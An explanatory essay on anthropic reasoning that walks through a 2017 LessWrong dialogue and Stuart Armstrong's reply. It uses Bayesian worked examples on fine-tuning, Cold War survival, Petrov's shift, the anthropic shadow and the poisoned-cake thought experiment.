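# Five short anthropic examples from 2017 and Stuart Armstrong's answer to them

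## The 2017 dialogue and Armstrong's reply

Anthropic reasoning draws conclusions from the fact that we exist and can observe anything at all. *Anthropics*, a topic page on the rationality and AI discussion site LessWrong, defines the subject as the study of how this fact gives us evidence about the world, whatever we observe. The field's best-known idea is the anthropic principle, which says that, given that we exist, whatever our existence requires must have happened.

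The standard illustration is the Earth's distance from the Sun. The oceans would boil if the Earth were much closer and freeze if it were much farther away. But anyone who can ask why we live on a habitable planet must already live on one, so it isn't surprising that we do, however many dead planets there are.

The argument so far is hard to dispute. It becomes doubtful when people go from "this should not surprise us" to "this is not evidence of anything".

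### Five examples on Petrov Day

Optimization Process (2017), in *The anthropic principle*, followed that slide to its end. The author, who writes under that pseudonym, posted the piece on 26 September 2017, which was Petrov Day. On that date in 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a missile early-warning alarm was false. The author says that friends start talking about nuclear war around that time of year, and that some of them support their warnings with the words "Anthropic principle". The piece's stated aim is to teach people to use the principle responsibly.

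It takes the form of a conversation between Avery, who makes the bold claims, and Brook, who doubts them.

1. **Design.** Avery thinks the constants of physics suit life so precisely that somebody must have designed the universe for it. Brook answers that we could only ever find ourselves in a universe that supports life, so our existence cannot help us tell a designed universe from a lucky one.
2. **The Cold War.** Avery says humanity was incredibly lucky to survive, and Brook suspects exaggeration, because a theory that made survival very unlikely ought to lose credibility once we have survived. Avery turns Brook's own principle around: if the world had ended, nobody would be here to talk about it, so survival should not surprise us.
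3. **Petrov's shift.** Avery has read that the other officers on the rota had learned only to follow orders, which would mean that survival depended on who was on duty. Brook objects that this makes the story less believable still, and Avery coughs the words "anthropic principle".
4. **The uranium ball.** Avery hands Brook a small, heavy ball and says it is supercritical uranium, enough to start a runaway chain reaction in under a microsecond. That the two of them are still alive is, Avery insists, no evidence against this.
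5. **The gunshot.** Avery claims to have just shot Brook, who sees no bullet hole in the wall. A Brook who saw a hole would have been a different Brook, Avery replies, so the missing hole is no evidence either.

All five examples use the same argument, that our being here is no evidence because we could not be here otherwise. Brook, the sceptic, introduces it against the argument from design, where it sounds respectable, and many readers will have used it themselves. Avery then uses it against Brook for the rest of the conversation. Brook partly concedes when Avery applies it to the Cold War. Brook refuses to consider it for Petrov's shift, but doesn't explain why an argument that was acceptable a minute ago no longer is. When Avery applies it to the uranium, Brook calls it sophistry but cannot find the flaw.

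In the gunshot example, Brook protests that seeing a bullet hole doesn't kill anybody, and Avery answers that the argument never depended on death. The Brook who saw no hole exists only if there was no hole to see, just as the human race exists only if nobody blew it up. If that is a reason to ignore the lack of a hole in the wall, it is a reason to ignore any observation, since every observer could say the same about what they have just observed. Brook sees this at once: "You're asking me to throw out the whole notion of evidence!"

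Avery then admits to joking and asks when the joke began. Brook can only place it somewhere between the story of Petrov Day and the claim about the uranium. Neither can say where Avery stopped applying the principle correctly. Optimization Process, the author, also claims to have no idea whether the principle is legitimate or how to use it, "or even whether it has any valid uses".

### The principle as a conditional probability

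Much of the fog lifts once the principle is on paper. The notation P(A | B) stands for the probability of A given that B is true. The anthropic principle is then

P(the universe has the conditions for life | we live) ≈ 1.

Several different claims are called the anthropic principle. In January 2019 Stuart Armstrong, who had earlier replied to the dialogue, compared five of them. Two come from the astrophysicist Brandon Carter and two from the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler.

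| Version | What is (almost) certain | Given that |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | the universe allows life | we live |
| Weak (Carter) | our place and time in the universe allow life | our place and time contain observers |
| Weak (Barrow and Tipler) | the universe allows life | carbon-based life exists |
| Strong (Carter) | the universe allows life | observers exist |
| Strong (Barrow and Tipler) | the universe, or multiverse, allows life | (no condition) |

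Armstrong regards every version with a condition as trivially true and the differences between them as unimportant. He thinks the version without a condition is wrong. He suspects that Barrow and Tipler mixed up probability as a frequency across many cases with probability as a degree of confidence.

In *Rethinking the Anthropic Principle*, Azhar and Linnemann (2025) point out that the phrase "our presence as observers" in the standard statement of the anthropic principle can be interpreted in more than one way. This ambiguity probably matters little for the dialogue, because the conditional versions in the table are true whether "we" means humans, carbon-based life or observers of any sort.

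Little follows from the trivial truth that if we live, the universe permits life. We can't infer from it how the universe came to permit life, or how close anyone came to ending it in 1983. To answer those questions, we need the probability of a different claim given our existence, such as P(somebody designed the universe | we live) or P(the Cold War was very dangerous | we survived). Calculating these probabilities requires Bayes' rule.

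### Bayes' rule and the waiting room

Bayes' rule is the standard recipe for changing one's mind in proportion to the evidence. It is easiest to use with odds. The prior is how probable a hypothesis was before we took some piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is how probable it is afterwards. The likelihood is the probability that the hypothesis gives to the evidence. For two competing hypotheses,

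posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood under one ÷ likelihood under the other).

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, illustrates this with a medical test. In a population with one sick person for every four healthy ones, the prior odds of sickness are 1 : 4. The test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, so a positive result is three times as likely from a sick person as from a healthy one. Multiplying 1 : 4 by 3 : 1 gives posterior odds of 3 : 4, which raises the probability of sickness from 20% to about 43%.

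A patient who tests positive is still more likely to be healthy than sick, even though the result has raised the odds of sickness. The size of that shift depends only on the ratio of the likelihoods. A weaker test that caught 9% of the sick and wrongly flagged 3% of the healthy would shift the odds by the same factor. This matters for evidence such as human survival, which might have been unlikely on every hypothesis under consideration.

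The dialogue depends mainly on one more concept, screening off. A fact screens off a second fact from a third if, once we know the first, learning the second no longer changes the probability of the third. For example, a falling barometer is correlated with storms, but someone who already knows the air pressure learns nothing more about the storm by looking at the barometer. The term comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* formally defines C as screening off the correlation between A and B when A and B are uncorrelated conditional on C.

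The medical example can be extended in a way that appears in neither the dialogue nor Armstrong's reply. Suppose a clinic tests 100 people from that population, 20 sick and 80 healthy, and calls back only those who test positive. The waiting room then holds 42 people, 18 sick and 24 healthy. Everyone in the room is certain to have tested positive, whether sick or healthy, so being in the room screens off a person's health from their test result.

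One of the 42 might reason, "I couldn't be sitting here if my test had been negative, so my positive test is no evidence that I'm sick." The premise is true, but the conclusion is false. In the room, 18 of the 42 people are sick, the same 43% as before, and continuing to believe the original 20% would be a mistake that could have serious consequences. The patient has used the probability of a positive test given a seat in the room, which is 1 for everybody, when Bayes' rule requires the probability of a positive test given sickness or health, which is 90% or 30%.

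### What Armstrong replied

Armstrong was then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. LessWrong dates his reply to 8:57 UTC on 1 November 2017, and within ten minutes he had linked to it twice in the comments under the dialogue. The dialogue was then five weeks old. He calls it an old post, says it is wrong, "but very convincingly wrong", and admits it fooled him for a while.

Armstrong (2017) argues in *Anthropic reasoning isn't magic* that our survival is ordinary evidence, which raises the probability of hypotheses that made survival more likely and lowers the probability of those that made it less likely. In his view, this update still holds even though we could only be discussing the matter if we had survived.

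On this account, Avery's claim about the Cold War is the same as the waiting-room patient's. Armstrong agrees that, given that the two characters are talking, humanity almost certainly survived, whether the Cold War was safe or dangerous. But he denies that survival therefore leaves our estimate of the danger unchanged.

An obvious objection to the parallel is that people who test negative carry on with their lives, whereas extinction leaves no observers. Perhaps evidence works differently in that case.

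*Anthropic reasoning without duplicates is just standard*, a longer defence of the same position, addresses this with a story about two roads through a wood. A traveller takes road A, comes out safely, hears from a friend that one of the roads had a booby trap, and concludes that it must have been road B. The traveller would conclude the same if the friend had mentioned a roadblock, or a stretch of road in fluorescent pink paint that no one could have missed. Now suppose the trap does not kill instantly, and a traveller on the wrong road would see at ten o'clock that death was coming. At ten o'clock, a traveller on either road is alive and knows which one has the trap. Up to that moment the deadly case is the same as the harmless ones, so ordinary updating applies to all of them, and the lucky traveller learns nothing new from what would have happened to the unlucky one a moment later.

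Someone who still wants death to be special has to accept odd consequences. Today's probabilities would depend on how exactly one would have died, and a detective's discovery that the trap was visible from the previous bend could change them. I.e. the risk of a future war might hinge on how much warning the victims of a past one would have had. This seems to me [...]

*(Correction: delete the unfinished sentence "This seems to me [...]" above. The paragraph ends at "would have had".)*

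That is a serious drawback, but the argument assumes that a person should update in the same way in the deadly and harmless versions of a situation. A determined opponent could reject that assumption, and even according to the post, the argument probably depends on it more than on any other.

Armstrong also says that the dialogue can be answered without SSA or SIA, two rival rules for reasoning about which observer one is. He later gave a reason in *Anthropics over-simplified* (2020), where he says that the rival theories differ over priors but that updates work the same way in all of them. In *SIA is basically just Bayesian updating on existence* (2021), he adds that a famous puzzle about duplicated people has misled readers into thinking that anthropic reasoning is always about duplicates.

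Armstrong's reply is short and works through only the Cold War example in full. On the argument from design, he says Brook is arguably right, but only because we lack sensible priors about universes. If we had them, we could update as usual. He says in a single sentence that the same approach works for Petrov's shift, the uranium ball and the gunshot, so any detailed solution to those three is an extension of his method.

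Armstrong answers the author's doubt about whether anthropic reasoning has valid uses by saying that it still helps with questions about the habitability of our planet and the intelligence of other animals. Given that we exist, it is not very surprising that our close relatives are intelligent too. Dolphins and octopuses are much better evidence about how readily intelligence evolves, because our existence does not make their intelligence likely.

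Armstrong uses no decision theory in the reply, although on 20 September 2017, six days before the dialogue appeared, he had announced the publication of his anthropic decision theory, a method for choosing actions without assigning probabilities to which observer one is. The reply is only about what to believe, and nobody in the five examples has to choose between actions based on those beliefs.

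## A fine-tuned universe, the Cold War and the Petrov incident

### Design and the missing numbers

Avery's case for a designer starts from fine-tuning, the claim that life depends on the physical constants having almost exactly the values they have. If the speed of light, Planck's constant or the mass of the electron differed by a few per cent, Avery says, there would be no atoms and nothing complicated enough to evolve. Brook replies that our existence doesn't help us decide whether there is a designer, unless we can work out, from inside a single universe, sensible priors for how often universes support life with and without a designer.

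The argument depends on that proviso. Applying Bayes' rule requires the probability of life in a designed universe, the probability of life in an undesigned one, and a prior probability that there is a designer. Brook calls the first two priors, though strictly they are likelihoods, and leaves out the third. Neither the dialogue nor Armstrong gives figures, so the ones here are invented. Someone might start out 1% confident in a designer and assume that a designed universe is certain to contain life. If one undesigned universe in 1,000 would contain life, our existence raises the probability of a designer from 1% to 91%. If half of them would, it rises to only 2%. We have observed only one universe, so we don't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

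This is why Armstrong calls the example "arguably legit" in *Anthropic reasoning isn’t magic*. His judgment does not depend on the fact that we could never have observed a lifeless universe.

He also warns anyone who thinks they do have the priors. Our existence strongly favours the hypothesis that a deity built the universe specifically for humans. But that hypothesis is only one part of the broader hypothesis that a deity built it for thinking beings of some kind, which gains much less support.

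Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely kinds of thinking being and a universe contains at most one of them. A deity who wanted humans produces humans for certain. A deity who wanted some kind of thinking being, but we don't know which, produces humans one time in 1,000. If an undesigned universe has a one in ten chance of producing thinking beings at all, it produces humans one time in 10,000. Compared with no designer, our existence favours the deity who wanted humans by 10,000 to 1 and the broader hypothesis by only 10 to 1. But the hypothesis that the deity wanted humans should have a prior 1,000 times lower, because it picks out one of 1,000 kinds in advance, and this cancels its advantage over the broader hypothesis. In a later post, Armstrong imagines aliens called Smulons, who could argue just as well for a god who wanted Smulons.

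One reader who commented under the dialogue doubted that sensible priors over the constants exist at all. "A few per cent" sounds like a narrow target because, in ordinary life, many causes change a quantity and we know roughly how much it tends to vary. If the universe just is what it is, nothing changes its constants, so we have no such basis for calling a range narrow. We would need a probability measure, a rule that gives each range of possible values its share of the probability. Spreading the probability evenly doesn't work if a constant could have had any positive value. If every interval of a given width gets the same positive share, the total is infinite. If every interval gets zero, the range that permits life has probability zero however wide it is, so even a universe that tolerated enormous changes in its constants would count as fine-tuned.

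Armstrong has since raised another possibility, that undiscovered physics forces the constants to have the values they do. He thinks this is unlikely, but says our observations greatly increase its probability. So "undesigned" covers at least two hypotheses, luck and necessity, and the probability of life is very different under each.

Another commenter applied Brook's proviso to the later examples. The commenter thought we can more or less derive sensible priors, though imprecise ones, from inside a single Cold War for how often such a conflict leaves people alive. There has been only one nuclear cold war, but we can estimate how many bombs each side would have launched and what damage the bombs would have done. For the uranium ball, we can very obviously derive sensible priors. The excuse that works for the universe therefore gets weaker as the dialogue goes on.

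### Surviving the Cold War

Brook's first reaction to the Cold War was sound. Our survival should shift the odds by a factor of 1,000 toward a theory in which survival was certain and away from one in which we had a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving.

Many people sincerely hold Avery's view that survival is no evidence. The undated post *we live in the luckiest timeline* claims that we can learn almost nothing about extinction risks from having survived them, and that it was to some degree inevitable that Petrov waited for more evidence. In *Anthropics made easy?* (2018), Armstrong reports asking seven people at or around an effective altruism conference whether our survival is evidence that the Cold War was less dangerous. Five got it wrong, and he says he had only realised the answer himself a few months earlier.

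His derivation sorts the possible Cold Wars into "safe" and "dangerous" and uses "talking" for the fact that Avery and Brook are having their conversation. Avery's point is then

P(survival | talking, safe) ≈ P(survival | talking, dangerous) ≈ 1.

Their conversation screens off the danger from the survival. This is true, but it is a statement about the probability of survival, and the two of them were arguing about the probability of danger. For that we need

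P(dangerous | survival) = P(dangerous) × P(survival | dangerous) ÷ P(survival).

A dangerous Cold War is by definition one that humanity had a worse than average chance of surviving. So P(survival | dangerous) is smaller than P(survival), and therefore P(dangerous | survival) must be smaller than P(dangerous).

In 2020, Armstrong gave a numerical example in which someone enters a bunker in 1956 and comes out in 2020 to find that there has been no nuclear war. The chance of no war is 3/4 if the Cold War was safe and 1/4 if it was dangerous. With even priors, the overall chance of no war is 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/2. The probability that the Cold War was dangerous therefore falls from 1/2 to (1/2 × 1/4) ÷ 1/2 = 1/4.

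A quarter is still a high probability. Avery's practical advice was never to get into such a situation again, and someone who fully accepts Armstrong's argument can still take that advice. On these figures, a second Cold War would end in nuclear war with probability 37.5%, down from 50% before the update.

In January 2019 he ran the argument backwards. Suppose survival really were no evidence, so that P(safe | survival) = P(safe). Bayes' rule then gives

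P(survival | safe) = P(safe | survival) × P(survival) ÷ P(safe) = P(survival),

and the same steps give P(survival | dangerous) = P(survival). The safe and the dangerous Cold War would carry exactly the same risk, which contradicts the labels.

Weakening the claim to say that survival is some evidence, but not much, doesn't help, because a smaller update requires different risks. If survival lowers the probability of "dangerous" only from 50% to 40%, the likelihood ratio is 2 : 3. If the chance of surviving the safe Cold War was 3/4, the chance of surviving the dangerous one must then have been 1/2, not the 1/4 we started with.

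A commenter under *Anthropics made easy?* uses a game show to answer the complaint that nobody can ask the dead. Six contestants face a safer challenge and six face a dangerous one. Half of the first group and a third of the second get through, and the losers just go home. Three winners come from the safer challenge and two from the dangerous one, so a winner has a 60% chance of having faced the safer challenge. An interviewer finds this proportion among the winners whether they talk to all twelve contestants or only to the winners, because the losers' answers don't affect it.

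The commenter compares this with asking for the chance of scoring at least 10 with two dice, given that the first die shows a 4. We list the 36 possible rolls, cross out the 30 in which the first die shows something else, and find that one of the remaining six reaches 10. "Given that we survived" likewise means that we cross out the histories in which we did not, so it makes no difference whether those histories contain people who could answer questions. But if some survivors are unable to ask, for example because they are in a coma, then being able to ask is further evidence.

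The same comment also clarifies that P(survival) in Armstrong's formula is the probability assigned by someone who doesn't yet know whether humanity survived. People living after the Cold War already know that it did, so they assign survival a probability of 1. Hearing about it again can't change their beliefs because they have already used that evidence.

### Petrov and the other five officers

Brook objects to the story about Petrov's colleagues by applying the same rule to a smaller claim. If six officers were on the rota and five would have launched, humanity had one chance in six of surviving the false alarm. Brook says we should discount the story by a factor of six, just as we would if Petrov had rolled a die and ignored the alarm only on a 1.

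Suppose we were 90% confident in the report before taking survival into account, and that the only alternative is that none of the six would have launched. The odds go from 9 : 1 to 9 : 6, so our confidence falls to 60%, and the report is still more likely true than false. Brook's penalty also depends on the alternative. If the alternative is that three of the six would have launched, the penalty is only threefold and our confidence falls to 75%. If we keep the first alternative, but the officers' superiors would have stopped half of the launches, our confidence falls only to 84%.

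Neither the dialogue nor Armstrong mentions that we know Petrov was on duty, as well as that humanity survived. If the report is true, survival required Petrov to be on duty. If none of the six officers would have launched, the chance that Petrov was on duty was one in six. Learning that it was Petrov therefore favours the report by 6 to 1, which exactly cancels Brook's penalty and returns the probability to 90%.

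This only works if we had an independent reason to single Petrov out, such as personnel records from before the alarm. The story about the officers may have grown up afterwards, to explain why the one on duty had held back. In that case, whoever was on duty would have been remembered as the exception, so learning that it was Petrov gives us no evidence, and our confidence stays at 60%. Brook does suspect that Petrov's account was garbled before Avery read it. That suspicion is a better argument than the sixfold penalty, which depends on it.

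### Near misses

Armstrong says in passing that near misses might raise our estimate of how dangerous the Cold War was, and that this doesn't detract from his result, but he gives no calculation. An invented example shows how both claims can be true.

Suppose the Cold War was, a priori, equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A safe Cold War has a 10% chance of producing a serious false alarm, and a dangerous one has a 60% chance. If there is an alarm, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving in the safe case and a 50% chance in the dangerous one. If there is no alarm, humanity certainly survives.

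| What we have learned | Probability if safe | Probability if dangerous | Resulting probability of "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 50% |
| We survived | 99% | 70% | 41% |
| We survived and there was no alarm | 90% | 40% | 31% |
| There was an alarm (outcome unknown) | 10% | 60% | 86% |
| There was an alarm and we survived it | 9% | 30% | 77% |

Survival is always evidence of safety. It lowers the probability of "dangerous" from 50% to 41% when we know nothing about alarms, and from 86% to 77% when we know there was one. An alarm is evidence of danger, and in this example it is stronger evidence than survival. So Avery can reasonably cite the list of nuclear close calls as evidence of danger, as long as Avery also takes the survivals into account.

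A long list of near misses is also evidence that the typical one was less dangerous than it seems. If each of twenty alarms had a 50% chance of starting a war, the chance of getting through them all would be about one in a million. If each had a 5% chance, the chance of getting through them all rises to 36%. Our survival therefore favours the 5% estimate by roughly 375,000 to 1. We should conclude that alarms were common and that most were much less likely to end in war than the stories suggest.

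Buck Shlegeris describes the resulting disagreement in *How good is humanity at coordination?* (2020). One camp concludes from the near misses and reckless decisions that we can't trust people with extremely dangerous technology. The other points out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and concludes that people handle it rather well. Shlegeris, who leans towards the first camp, admits that in 1945 he would have bet on nuclear war and lost, but thinks he would have won most bets on whether governments would do specific reckless things. The second camp doesn't trust the stories and prefers evidence that nobody can exaggerate.

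Both camps are updating on real evidence. Much of their disagreement is about how much more often a dangerous world produces frightening stories than a safe one does. The example above assumed six times as often. If people enjoy such stories so much that safe and dangerous worlds produce them equally often, as Brook half suspects, hearing one is not evidence either way, and our estimate returns to 41%.

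### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom made an argument related to Avery's in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). They argued that we systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would have wiped out observers, because we base our estimates on a record that only survivors can read. They had in mind asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes and nearby stellar explosions. An earlier paper, *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), had already presented a toy model of the idea, with an "overconfidence parameter" for the size of the error.

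In the best-known example, a supervolcano has a 1/2 chance of erupting in each period, and humanity has a 1/10 chance of surviving each eruption. In any period, the probability that an eruption occurs and humanity survives it is 0.05, and the total probability that humanity survives is 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55. Survivors will therefore find eruptions in about 0.05 ÷ 0.55 = 1/11 of their past periods, although the true rate is 5.5 times as high.

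All of that is correct, but Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that it doesn't follow that people who find eruptions in 1/11 of their past periods should suspect a true rate of 1/2, because two effects cancel out. Given that we survived, a quiet record points to a true rate higher than the one we observe. But the fact that we survived so long points to a low rate, and the argument for the shadow leaves this out. Thomas calls the omission a form of base-rate neglect, the mistake of judging a test result without considering how common the disease is.

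The cancellation is easy to see in a formula. Let e be the unknown chance of an eruption in each period and s the known chance of surviving one. The probability of a particular history with k eruptions in n periods, none of them fatal, is

eᵏ × (1 − e)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × sᵏ.

The last factor depends on the deadliness of eruptions but not their frequency, so it has no effect on our estimate of e. The remaining factors are the formula for a coin that lands heads k times in n tosses, so the best-supported value of e is k/n.

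The two effects can differ greatly in size. Among histories that humanity survives, a record of 10 eruptions in 110 periods is about 800,000 times more probable at a true rate of 1/2 than at 1/11. This is the shadow, but surviving all 110 periods is about 3 × 10²⁴ times more probable at 1/11 than at 1/2.

Thomas also imagines a Martian called Jill, who studies the Earth's record from a planet with no dangerous volcanoes. Jill could have found a fatal eruption in that record, but a human called Jack could not have. Yet they know the same facts about the Earth, so it would be strange if they had to draw different conclusions from them.

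Survivorship bias is real. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, we learn little about the diet from the fact that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, we would learn a great deal. Thomas uses the two cases to show that the bias comes from how the sample was chosen, and that we can only hear from survivors doesn't settle which case we are in.

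Toby Crisford had reached much the same conclusion in *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), a post that he labelled "extremely uncertain". He replaces extinction with a catastrophe that sometimes turns the sky permanently green. People under a blue sky would be right that their record must be unusually quiet, but once they have the record, the colour of the sky gives them no further evidence about the rate of catastrophes. A commenter objected that in the real case we could never have seen the green sky and must treat the blue one as certain from the start, but has since disowned the argument.

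Crisford's other example shows how much harm the mistake can do. You pick one of two guns at random for a game of Russian roulette. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pull the trigger, survive, and have to play again with either gun. Players who keep their gun survive both rounds about half the time, while players who switch survive about one time in 1,000. Yet if you could learn nothing from surviving the first round, you would have no reason to prefer the gun in your hand.

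Armstrong did find assumptions under which the anthropic shadow would exist. There must be a great many inhabited planets, and the reference class must include only observers who live at the same point in their planet's history as we do. He considers that class arbitrary, and nobody has said what "the same point" would mean for aliens.

The more familiar anthropic rules do not support the anthropic shadow. Jessica Taylor's *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* (2023) applies both SSA and SIA to the Cold War. SSA treats you as a random draw from the actual observers in your reference class. SIA treats you as a random draw from all possible observers, and so favours worlds with more of them. In Taylor's example, a Cold War has a 99% chance of killing everyone if the underlying risk is high and a 10% chance if it is low. Before you account for the Cold War being over, the probability of high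 risk is 50% under SSA and 43.6% under SIA. Afterwards it is 1.1% under both, because all the remaining possible worlds have the same population. Taylor also reports Michael Vassar's point that most nuclear wars would leave some survivors, who would rebuild, so if such wars were common we should expect to find the remains of one in our past.

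## The uranium ball and the gunshot

### The ball that did not explode

Armstrong left the last two examples to the reader, so the calculations below use invented numbers to apply the method of *Anthropic reasoning isn't magic* to them.

Avery claims that the ball is supercritical uranium. Brook wants to say that it is some other dense metal. The evidence is that both of them are still alive. An ordinary lump of metal would not kill them, so the likelihood of survival under Brook's hypothesis is close to 1. Under Avery's hypothesis, the ball should explode in less than a microsecond, but suppose, very generously, that it has an even chance of not exploding in each microsecond. Its chance of lasting 100 microseconds is then (1/2)¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰.

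Suppose also that Brook trusts Avery enough to start 99.9% sure the ball is uranium. The odds of uranium against another metal begin at 999 : 1 and fall to about 1 : 10²⁷ after a ten-thousandth of a second.

Avery describes their survival as unfathomably unlikely. That probability is the likelihood in Bayes' rule, and the smaller it is, the more strongly survival counts against the ball being uranium that would have exploded. Survival is equally likely if the ball is platinum, osmium, tungsten or a piece of uranium too small to sustain a chain reaction, so Brook needs other evidence to choose between those.

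nostalgebraist2point0, who commented under the dialogue, thinks the example exploits ambiguity about what the probabilities are conditional on. If you take it as given that you are beside a supercritical ball of uranium and alive to talk about it, you have assumed something so improbable that strange conclusions follow. Even then, nostalgebraist2point0 would sooner suspect some unknown physical intervention than believe that the neutrons all happened to miss. On the figures above, if there were one chance in a billion that somebody had secretly found a way to stop the reaction, that explanation would beat luck by about 10²¹ to 1.

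But Brook has no reason to assume the ball is supercritical uranium. Brook knows only that somebody *said* it was and that nobody has died. From this, nostalgebraist2point0 concludes that the speaker is probably lying or trolling.

The same commenter also rejects Avery's rule that you may not use the fact that you are alive as evidence. For example, the fact that you are alive is weak evidence that your country does not execute people for having your first name.

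### From death to any observation

Avery explains the missing wound by saying that the bullet tunnelled through Brook's body, a quantum effect that is extremely improbable for something as large as a bullet. Avery concludes that they must be in a very rare Everett branch, one of the parallel histories in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Brook answers that in nearly all the branches where a bullet passed through harmlessly, the wall would still have a hole in it.

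This is a good reply. If Avery fired, the probability that Brook is alive and sees no hole is the small chance that the bullet tunnelled times the small chance that it then left no visible mark. Even if Brook ignores the first chance, treating survival as no evidence, the second still gives strong evidence that Avery never fired. If one such bullet in a million leaves no visible mark, the bare wall favours "Avery never fired" by a million to one.

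So Avery must also get rid of the second number, and does so by claiming that a Brook who saw a hole would have been a different Brook. In Bayes' rule, this gives whatever you have just observed a likelihood of 1 under every hypothesis, so the posterior always equals the prior. By that reasoning, no doctor could learn anything from a test result, and Avery could have learned nothing about Petrov from an article.

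In January 2019 Armstrong used a similar absurdity to discredit the argument about survival. He imagined people who lose a lottery and reason that, if they had won, a losing version of them would not be around to observe it, hence they can learn nothing from their loss about the odds of winning. The premise is true, since people who have seen their ticket lose certainly didn't win, however good the odds were. Armstrong places the error entirely in the "hence" that joins this premise to the conclusion.

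The mistake is easy to see in a raffle. Suppose you have entered either a generous raffle, where 90% of tickets win, or a stingy one, where 10% win, and you think each is equally likely. If your ticket loses, the probability that you entered the stingy raffle rises from 50% to 90%.

Armstrong expected people to object that a dead observer is different from a disappointed one. He says he could reply by inventing "half-observers" to fill in a gradual range between the two cases, but he thinks that would be a mistake, because anyone can justify some difference between them with enough effort. The lottery shows that the form of the argument is invalid, though it doesn't prove that death makes no difference. People who think death is special therefore need a separate reason.

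He also gives a rule for avoiding the opposite mistake, which is to treat whatever we can see as a fair sample of what exists. We should update on the fact that we see something. Most hedge funds that we can see are successful, but the worst ones tend to go bankrupt and disappear, so it doesn't follow that most hedge funds succeed. In the same way, the life around us doesn't show that the universe is full of it. Armstrong compares a theory that gives every planet a 25% chance of life with one that makes life certain on Earth and impossible everywhere else. Our existence favours the second by four to one, although it describes an almost empty universe. (The second theory may of course deserve a far lower prior.)

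Brook applies the rule by asking what a look at the wall would have revealed if Avery had fired and if Avery had not. In good light a hole would have been visible, so not seeing one is strong evidence that Avery did not fire. In the dark Brook would have seen no hole either way, so the observation would be worthless as evidence. How we come to observe something matters because it changes the likelihoods.

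### The poisoned cake

Armstrong's *Non-poisonous cake* directly tests whether death changes an update. Somebody tosses a coin that is equally likely to be fair, biased to land heads 3/4 of the time, or biased to land tails 3/4 of the time. The coin stays covered while you eat a cake. Then you uncover it and see tails.

The likelihoods of tails are 1/4 for the heads-biased coin, 1/2 for the fair one and 3/4 for the tails-biased one, a ratio of 1 : 2 : 3. Because the priors are equal, the posteriors are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Multiplying each coin's posterior by its chance of landing tails, and adding up the results, gives the chance of tails on the next toss:

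1/24 + 4/24 + 9/24 = 14/24 = 7/12.

Now you learn that, if the coin had come up heads, the cake would have been poisoned and you would have died before you could see the result. Armstrong cannot see why this should change the 7/12, and he points out that, with an ethics board's approval, we could run the experiment and let the survivors toss their coins again.

Here is what we should expect with 1,200 people, 400 for each kind of coin:

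| Coin | People | First toss tails (survivors) | Second toss also tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads-biased | 400 | 100 | 25 |
| Fair | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| Tails-biased | 400 | 300 | 225 |
| Total | 1,200 | 600 | 350 |

Of the 600 survivors, 350 (7/12) get tails again. A survivor who followed Avery and refused to treat survival as evidence would still think the three coins equally likely, and so would put the chance of tails at 1/2 and accept even odds on heads. As a group, survivors who bet this way would lose money.

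If you knew about the poison in advance, you wouldn't need to uncover the coin, because "I survived the cake" carries the same information as "the coin was tails" and leads to the same update. Armstrong adds a version without death, in which someone creates you only if the coin lands tails. Given that you exist, you should again bet on the next toss at 7/12. He limits these conclusions to cases without exact duplicates.

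### The firing squad

Philosophers were arguing about the same question long before the dialogue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning* traces the best-known example to John Leslie's 1989 work. In it, a prisoner faces a firing squad, hears all the marksmen fire, and is astonished to be alive. Philosophers ask whether the prisoner may suspect that the marksmen meant to miss.

Almost everyone says yes, and Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Suppose there are twelve marksmen, and each misses one shot in ten by accident. All twelve will then miss by accident one time in 10¹². A prisoner who had put the chance of a plot to miss at one in a million should now favour the plot by about a million to one.

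Elliott Sober's position, however, implies that the prisoner's survival is no evidence of a plot. Sober was criticising the argument that fine-tuning is evidence for a designer. He held that we must compare the likelihoods after allowing for an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because we can observe only what is compatible with our existence. In 2003 he put this as "We exist, and if we exist, the constants must be right". Given that, the constants are certain to be right whether or not there is a designer, so they favour neither hypothesis. The same reasoning applies to the prisoner's survival, but Leslie, Jonathan Weisberg and Matthew Kotzen all find that result very implausible.

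Sober's worry is reasonable in other cases. The astronomer Arthur Eddington imagined a fisherman whose net lets small fish escape. The net would come up full of large fish whether small fish were rare or common, so the catch doesn't show which is true. But the firing squad could have killed the prisoner, so his survival can count as evidence. Likewise, if the fisherman's net often came up empty, any catch would be some evidence that large fish were plentiful.

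Weisberg replies that Sober took too much as given. The conditional "If we exist, the constants must be right" is enough to describe the selection effect, without adding that we do exist. The prisoner could have accepted a similar conditional the night before: "If I am alive tomorrow to think about this, they will all have missed." That statement is true, but it doesn't make survival any more likely.

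Kotzen instead treats information about how we came to make an observation as part of the evidence, so each hypothesis has to account for both the observation and the process behind it. Others evaluate the evidence from the position of an imagined person who doesn't yet know that the universe permits life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Bradley Monton's point that such a person would, somewhat bizarrely, have to be unaware of being alive. This is a difficulty for the argument from design, but not for the prisoner, who can remember last night's beliefs, or for Brook, who already had opinions about metals before Avery handed over the ball.

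One can also get around Sober's objection without using our existence as the evidence. Fumagalli (2025), in *The Universe’s Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation*, argues that the relevant evidence is the discovery that only a very narrow range of constants permits life. Physicists could have found that a wide range permits it, and we would have existed either way.

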